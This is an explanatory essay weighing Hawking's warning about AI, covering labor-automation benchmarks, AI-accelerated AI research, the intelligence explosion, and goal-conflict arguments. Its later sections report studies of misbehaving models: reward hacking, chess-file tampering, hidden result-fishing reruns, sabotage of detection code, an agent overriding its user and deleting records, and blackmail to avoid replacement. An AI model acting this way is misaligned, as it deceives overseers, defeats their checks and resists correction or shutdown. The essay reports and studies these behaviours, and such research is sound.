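The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that earn a 2 or a 3. An agent that got a 1 on 150 projects out of 200, a 2 on 40 and a 3 on 10 would have an automation rate of 25%. Nearly finished work earns no credit, which makes a high score hard to achieve but is fairly close to how people are paid for projects.

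In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on a test of digital labor automation. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model each scored about 21%.

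Some of the rise up to mid-2026 came from a better setup for the agents. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and had a second agent criticise the work before submission. The gains are still real, since a freelancer also does better with the right software and a demanding colleague.

### Where people are still ahead

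With a success rate of 41.3%, the best agent would fail to satisfy the client on almost three projects in five. The Center for AI Safety found that an agent's chance of success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models take minutes to finish some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't do some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game.

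The index also leaves out a lot of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need physical labour or interaction with other people, and the remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Even a score of 100% would therefore not mean that AI could do most jobs.

The largest gap between machines and people is in physical work. Brooks argued in 2014 that a dangerous AI would need dexterous hands, or other tools that could outdo people's, and thought this would probably take centuries. Progress here has been slower than in mathematics. The AI100 report, part of a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a body, such as a robot's) among the field's open grand challenges, Robohub reported in November 2026. It is unclear how much this gap matters to the warning, because outsmarting markets and manipulating leaders, two of the feats that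 Hawking and his co-authors imagined in 2014, don't require hands.

Office work without a fixed right answer is also hard for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field's progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

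Physics shows the same gap. GPT-6 Astra, which got 98% on the calculations, passed only 23.2% of its attempts at whole research projects in a test by You, Ke and colleagues. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) turned 56 projects that physicists had done into short instructions, like those a supervisor might give at the start. The agent had to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it had to get the numbers right and meet the requirements that the physicist considered essential to sound research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got all the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts but passed only 27.4%.

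When experts reviewed GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts, they found careless reasoning in 48% and poor intuition in 34%. Ignorance of physics was rarely the cause. A typical mistake was to check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not catch the error.

These pass rates come from a demanding test. The physicists had spent about 270 days on the average project, and the agents had ten hours. Most people, and probably most physicists, would pass none of the 56 in that time. The *Remote Labor Index* is similarly demanding because it compares the agent with a different specialist on each project, and hardly any freelancer can design a ring, animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan. The best agents already have a wider range of skills than any one person, but they usually lose to the right specialist for each job. Full AI in Hawking's sense would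 have to beat the specialists too.

One likely reason for the gap is the way developers train these systems. Training by reward needs a score, and a computer can score a proof or a numerical answer millions of times without human help. It can't yet do this reliably for a floor plan. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for the *Remote Labor Index* accepted 17.9% of the work of the model GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen.

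People also still choose most of the problems. Riemann posed the question that Claude answered. Chandra and colleagues say that agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and tend to propose ones full of details that a person would find dull. They also say that agents are bad at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. This is their impression from working with the agents, and they didn't measure it. AI research needs this kind of judgement too, so whether agents have it affects whether AI can speed up its own improvement.

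### Is it still too remote?

None of the researchers who answered Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right, since that period ended in March 2026 without it. Müller and Bostrom's respondents can't be judged yet, because a 50% chance by 2040 is compatible with almost any state of AI in 2026.

Ng's and Brooks's arguments have held up less well. Full AI doesn't exist, so nobody can strictly refute an estimate that it is centuries away, but most of the reasons they gave for that estimate no longer hold. Brooks wrote that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, would not help a machine to know that cats and dogs are more like each other than like salamanders, or to explain how it knew. Any current chatbot is a product of deep learning and can explain this in detail. Someone can still raise Searle's objection that the chatbot doesn't really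 know it, but the warning doesn't depend on whether it does.

Ng may have been right that human-level AI needed new algorithms. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It may not count as "significantly different", since it is still a neural network that learns from examples. Either way, the need for a new idea is a poor reason to expect a delay of centuries, because researchers may find one within two years.

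A modest version of the objection still holds. AI that beats people at everything, including open-ended and physical work, does not exist yet, and nobody knows when it will. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add that society will be slow to adopt whatever AI can do, though that concerns AI's effects more than its abilities. This version of the objection is a good answer to anyone who predicts the year such AI will arrive, but it is no reason to delay safety work that may take decades.

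In 2015, Ng's remark that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively was a stronger argument than the dates he gave. No capable general system existed to study, so research on controlling one had to be mostly theoretical. Researchers can now give a task to a model that proves famous theorems and observe whether it cheats.

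## Would AI improve itself at an ever-increasing rate?

AI research is intellectual work, so AI that surpasses people at such work could take over the job of making better AI. Hawking told the BBC that full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". This is a stronger claim than saying AI will help build AI, because it means each round of improvement would arrive sooner than the one before.

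### Good's argument

Hawking's sentence condenses an argument by I. J. Good, who had been a statistician on Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He then reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
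2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines would be better designers still, and could design even better ones.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is easy to miss because organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence just before it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which turned out to be too early.

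The third step is the weak point, because a machine that is better than people at design won't necessarily improve on itself by the same margin each time. If it designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. Each step might also take longer than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument doesn't establish how large the steps would be or how much time would pass between them.

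### When improvement runs away

Suppose that AI's capability takes 12 months to double the first time, and that each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. The time for all the doublings together is

12 + 12*r* + 12*r*² + 12*r*³ + …

If *r* is less than 1, this endless sum has a finite total of 12/(1 − *r*) months. With *r* = 0.7, the doublings take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit within 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth, and the total has no limit. If *r* is above 1, progress slows down.

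| *r* | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take | All doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39 months | 40 months |
| 0.9 | 78 months | 120 months |
| 1 | 120 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 312 months | no limit |

No real process could follow the top row to the end. With *r* = 0.7, the twentieth doubling would take about ten hours and the thirtieth about 17 minutes. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, and building a chip factory or a power station takes years. Experiments also take time, because nobody can know whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it. At some point these delays would push *r* above 1.

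If *r* stayed at 0.7 for ten doublings and progress then stopped, capability would still have grown a thousandfold in a little over three years. To answer Hawking, a sceptic therefore has to show that growth would slow down early, not just that it can't continue forever.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that its growth would then keep accelerating. To show how extreme that assumption can be, he cites a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.58. Thorstad compares such models to one from 1960 that projected an infinite world population by 2026. Population growth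 had been accelerating, but it then slowed, and the world had a little over eight billion people in 2026.

Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

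The chip example also supports the other side. Chips went on doubling in capacity about every two years through that whole period, because companies kept adding researchers and money. In the terms used above, *r* stayed near 1 although each improvement cost far more effort than the last. Bostrom's formula for the speed of progress makes the same point:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of the next improvement

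Thorstad is right that the difficulty rises, but if AI does the designing, the research effort rises too. Companies had to recruit and train every extra chip researcher, whereas a company with an AI researcher can run as many copies as its computers can handle. The value of *r* depends on whether effort or difficulty rises faster. Thorstad notes that some models of an intelligence explosion already account for the falling productivity.

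The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that effort would keep up as improvements became harder to find, because more intelligent designers are at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His evidence is that Turing was only fairly slightly more able than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies, more convincingly, that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when good ideas were easy to find, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

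He also expects bottlenecks. If AI can't speed up a tenth of a process, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast. A ten-week project that includes a week of waiting for an experiment still takes a week when AI does everything else instantly. This is a good argument against a literal intelligence explosion, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

Hardware has physical limits too. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing in more of them makes chips overheat, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits don't directly restrict software that gets more out of the same chips. He suspects that software may be approaching its own limits, but nobody knows how much more it can improve.

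Thorstad's last objection is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power raised programs' ratings only linearly. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no natural unit, so the same progress can look explosive on one scale and flat on another. This problem affects any measure of capability "doubling", including the table above, and is a reason to look at what AI can do in a laboratory.

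### Can AI do the research?

Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Any task that AI can't do could be a bottleneck in AI research, and coming up with new ideas is an obvious candidate.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a study in which Epoch AI tested this. The researchers picked a training method that people had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They chose two models that had never seen the paper describing it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. It had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI, and no internet access.

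Neither came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but also made training much slower. Correcting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training), while Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. A person would have to check all such work, which would use up some of the time the models saved.

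The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method, though its output didn't disclose this. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

This was a hard test because the human method had worked well enough to publish, and most ideas that researchers try don't work. A good researcher with one attempt and the same computers might well have failed too. The test also used only one human method for comparison, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

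Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional GPU credit and access to the open web to write a paper good enough for such a conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed it.

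The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original researchers', then dropped them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. They asked other AI systems for criticism dozens of times, and those systems never accepted the papers. The criticism often covered the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

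The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways, so the choice of model doesn't explain the result. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

### How much faster is AI research already?

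AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do a whole project. It now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that engineers increasingly have it write the tests and check the code as well.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had from 2021 to 2024. In July, METR (2026) estimated what that might mean for research output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. In one standard economic model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Output more than doubled in every model METR tried, but these results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was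 before, which may not be true because AI may well write longer or worse code.

The newest measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores of unreleased models. They took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

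- Since October 2025, Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.
- On an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It is only 1.4 times if the calculation includes other developers' models.
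- AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. METR calls this a guess.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

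Anthropic's own statements were close to METR's, though less so in public. In August the company published a report saying that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. After reading both versions, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

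Google DeepMind's safety rules set one warning level for AI that automates AI research and another for AI that accelerates it. FutureSearch notes that the documentation for DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both levels as not reached.

These figures will be hard to improve on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Staff surveys are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Trials that compare work with and without AI can instead underestimate the speedup. In February, METR (2026) found that its estimate from a trial of software developers was probably too low because the trial was missing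 the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

### From a speed-up to a runaway

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks that the doubling conceals a much larger change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in steps:

1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power. If only the software side speeds up, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
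2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the labour needed is higher again, at perhaps ten times.

On this estimate, every researcher at Anthropic does ten days' work in a day. Staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with the estimate, but METR distrusts this kind of self-report.

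Cotra concludes from this that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation can also support Thorstad's view. If ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, then the need for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas already offset most of what AI adds. By Cotra's square-root rule, doubling the pace of software progress again would take a further fourfold increase in labour, even if new ideas got no harder to find. AI might supply that labour, since models keep getting better and cheaper to run, but neither the rule nor METR's public figures show whether it will.

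A year of faster progress could be the start of a runaway or a single step up to a new steady pace. Such a step came after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index then rose at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

Another series in Clark's newsletter can be used to estimate *r*. It gives METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. It grew eight- to tenfold each year, or a little over three doublings, so *r* was close to 1. Progress was very fast but not clearly accelerating.

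METR's finding for the past year is the best evidence so far that *r* has dropped below 1, at least at one company. Lorica reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Establishing a runaway would take several more such years, with AI clearly causing the acceleration. AI also has not taken off "on its own", as Hawking warned it would. People at Anthropic still choose the research questions and decide which models to train.

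### Does the warning need a runaway?

Hawking and Good both described machines surpassing people by improving themselves. Companies could also reach superintelligence through ordinary research, with each generation of models taking as long to develop as the last or longer. In Hawking's comparison, the ants lose their anthill to the hydroelectric project however long its engineers took to become intelligent. Even if Thorstad is entirely right, AI could still surpass people, have the wrong goals and escape control.

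A runaway would shorten the time available to notice a problem and fix it. Suppose that after five doublings a model starts to misbehave in ways that people can see and study, and that after ten it could do so disastrously. The gap between the two would be five years at *r* = 1, but less than six months at *r* = 0.7. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that engineers will get only one try is much more believable at *r* = 0.7, while Barnett and colleagues' long middle period fits *r* = 1.

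Even if AI progress only doubled in speed and then held that pace, there would be half as much time for safety work. AI may speed up that work too, and the labs are counting on it. But safety research is at least as open-ended as the projects in Kirgis and colleagues' test, and someone would have to check whether the models had inflated their results, as both models did for Epoch AI.

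## Would an advanced AI pursue goals that conflict with ours?

Losing time for safety work matters only if something would go wrong without it, and Hawking worried about the AI's goals. When asked what he really believed, he said the risk "isn't malice but competence" and made his anthill comparison. CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) contrasts his answer with a belief in Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

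The engineer in Hawking's story has a good goal, clean electricity, and no feelings about ants either way, but drowns them as a side effect of building a dam. A more intelligent engineer with the same goal would build a better dam and still drown the ants. Skynet's hatred is a defect that its makers might notice or leave out, but the engineer has no such defect. An AI could harm people in the same way if its goal left out something they depend on and it was capable enough to achieve that goal.

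The comparison is unfair in one respect, since people design AI and train it to be useful to them, whereas ants had no part in designing the engineer. Hawking therefore also needs a reason to expect that AI's goals will conflict with ours. Two arguments from before 2014 give part of that reason, and experiments provide more. In all of them, a *goal* is an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about, so a system can have one without feeling anything.

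### Intelligence without good intentions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the first argument the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. For example, a chess program might search through possible moves and pick the one with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will use the same search to find the best way to lose, and will be just as skilled at it.

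Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For example, a very simple machine can't pursue a goal it can't represent, and a highly intelligent machine whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The idea resembles David Hume's view, published in 1739, that reason alone can't tell anyone what to want. Even if there are moral truths to discover, knowing one and acting on it are separate steps. Plenty of intelligent people commit fraud knowing it is wrong. Some people object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and do it. That objection rules out a brilliant machine with terrible goals only if moral knowledge always brings the motivation to act on it, and philosophers have never agreed on whether it does.

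The thesis is only that an intelligent machine *could* have goals that conflict with ours. It would still be true if every AI ever built turned out to be kind, so it shows less than people sometimes suppose.

### Means that suit almost any end

The second argument, which Hawking borrowed, is that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to survive and gather resources. It is meant to show that conflict is likely, not just possible. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) used it to argue that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. An AI that plants trees and one that cuts them down would both need land, money and computers. Bostrom calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis*: sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, called *instrumental goals*.

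Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might use up the whole Earth to build supercomputers for the job. Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026 without doing anything of the kind. That is mild evidence against a crude version of the argument, in which any system with a hard problem takes everything it can. It isn't evidence against the careful version, because Claude could complete the proof with the computers it already had and had no realistic way to seize the Earth.

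In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A toy case shows the idea. A robot must choose between two doors. One leads to a single room, the other to a corridor with nine rooms, and the robot will end up in one of the ten. Suppose its goals rank the rooms at random. Then each room is equally likely to be its favourite, and the chance that it picks the corridor is 9/10. With *n* rooms off the corridor, the chance is

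*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

which gets closer to 1 as *n* grows. The corridor stands for anything that keeps many outcomes within reach, such as money, computing power or staying switched on.

Several philosophers have since examined how much this kind of reasoning proves. Thorstad, who also disputes the intelligence explosion, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. An agent that walks into a corridor to keep more options open, for example, takes nothing away from anybody.

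In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow works out what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and prefer choices that leave it more options later. He finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving itself, and concludes that the argument only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe.

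Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* He thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a fishing fleet is more useful than a law firm to some agents and less useful to others. This problem shrinks as an agent's chance of gaining near-total power grows, because such power helps with almost any goal.

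The argument's weakest assumption is that an AI's goals are random, because training that favours helpfulness should make some goals far more common than others. But training could also make the problem worse, since developers reward agents for finishing long and difficult tasks, and agents that gather the resources they need will finish more of them. So the argument is a good reason to worry about an AI with ambitious goals of its own and a real chance of taking over, but little reason to worry about a system that books flights.

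### Would it want to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fear of AI projects "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, people want to dominate one another because they evolved competing for mates and food, and computers have no such history. Michael Shermer repeated the argument in the Scientific American column that quotes Musk's tweet about nukes. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

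This is a good answer to the *Terminator* films but a poor one to Hawking, whose engineer has no wish to dominate ants. Pinker also says that goals are separate from intelligence, which is almost exactly Bostrom's first thesis. Pinker takes this to mean that an intelligent machine needn't want power, while Bostrom takes it to mean that intelligence won't stop a machine from having harmful goals. Both are right, and their dispute is about instrumental goals. Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

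LeCun replied to Russell that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. The question is then whether designers can write safeguards that a more intelligent system won't get around, and current systems do get around simple ones.

Language models also weaken the evolutionary argument. Evolution did not shape them directly, but it shaped the people whose writing they learn from. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that training on human text exposes models to cheating, bias and deception as well as useful material. A model could pick up ambition in the same way.

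### Knowing what people want

Learning from human text can also count against the warning. In the older thought experiments, the AI was an optimiser that took its instructions literally. Musk's spam filter, for example, got rid of humans because nobody had told it that this was not what they meant. Any chatbot of 2026 would understand that. Matthew Barnett, one of the three writers who called the theory of doom unfalsifiable, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that describing human values to a machine was therefore turning out to be much easier than many had feared.

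Barnett's point means there is now much less danger of an AI destroying the world through a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to care.

There is now evidence that a model can recognise an action as cheating and still take it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks with fixed rules and checks whether they break the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes cases in which a model's written reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating, and the model then went ahead. When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some of those answers may be honest, because a model can misread the rules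 of a hacking test, but misreading doesn't explain cases in which the model had just identified the action as cheating.

Human values can also conflict with each other. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested models for bad conduct in simulated jobs. In one simulation, a founder who is closing his company asks an AI agent on his laptop to tell investors how much money they will get back. The files show that he has paid himself $35,000, and that his lawyer has told him to send nothing until she approves the figure. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the notices anyway and deleted the record of the payment when he asked, though it refused to falsify board minutes. In another run, it worked out what he was doing, passed facts from his files to the lawyer, and wrote to the investors after he had told it to stop. A good employee might well have warned the investors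 too, but an AI that overrides its user whenever it thinks that is right is hard to supervise, even if its values came from us.

Understanding is still useful because developers can build on it. Anthropic reports that training models to understand the document setting out their intended values helps later alignment training carry over to new situations. A literal-minded optimiser would have lacked the understanding that such training builds on.

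### How an AI learns to cheat

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program much too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of 123 runs. If only the final position is checked, editing the file works as well as playing better.

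This is reward hacking, as in the boat race. Training can also strengthen habits that only coincide with good work. OpenAI mentions an image classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of disease. Both methods gave much the same answers on the training images, so its developers could easily have believed it had learned to detect disease.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, describes a sillier case. At OpenAI, a program that scored models' answers during training gave slightly higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI used their answers to train new models, and soon several models were mentioning goblins too often. Nobody had asked for this or noticed that the scoring rewarded it.

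Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably help. MIRI cites a test in which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original instructions and 95% of the time when testers asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the task, and probed the test software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, which AISI thinks suggests that the details of training matter a great deal. The result counts against both the hope that models will stop cheating as they become more capable and the idea that intelligence by itself makes a system treacherous.

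### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published an experiment on whether an AI that learns to cheat at tasks could go on to harm people. They gave a model hints about how to trick its reward system, as The Decoder reports, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Around the time it was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misconduct scores also rose on all six other tests, none of which had rewarded misconduct. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it sabotaged the work about 12% of the time.

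The misconduct spread further when the training instructions forbade reward hacking and the model got away with it anyway. When the instructions said that cheating was fine in this setting, the model still cheated but mostly behaved well elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for repeatedly breaking rules learns to break rules in general, while a model that has permission learns only how to do an odd exercise. The hints made cheating far more likely, so the experiment shows what happens once a model learns to cheat, not how often ordinary training has this result.

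Cheating can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

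In most of the experiments the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Their conduct depended heavily on what they could see of other agents' work:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
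| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Adding one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, even when they had no example to copy. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early. When agents could see one cheater and the cheat wasn't labeled, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

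Part of this may be ordinary copying, since the cheat was the only working code the agents had seen. But the identical code spread much less without the "accepted" label, and agents often cited the acceptance as their reason, so Vaid thinks they took it as permission. In one experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

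Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. The results still show that a model's conduct can change with its setting, so a laboratory can't rely on measuring it once. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Luna working alone would have found a cheating rate of 7% and might then have deployed it in a team where the rate was above 90%.

### Goals or role-play?

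The most famous experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the best-known version, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it with another system and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Most other leading models did much the same in most of their runs.

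The scenario looks like a story, with a secret and a deadline that make blackmail the obvious next step. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) itself describes the scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas. Language models are trained to continue text, so perhaps they were only writing the next scene. If so, the blackmail isn't evidence of the models' own goals, just as writing a blackmailer isn't evidence that a novelist wants money.

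In the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in under 7% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. If the model misbehaved only because it had detected a test, one would expect the opposite. The result isn't conclusive, because a model playing a character in a story would also state that the situation was real.

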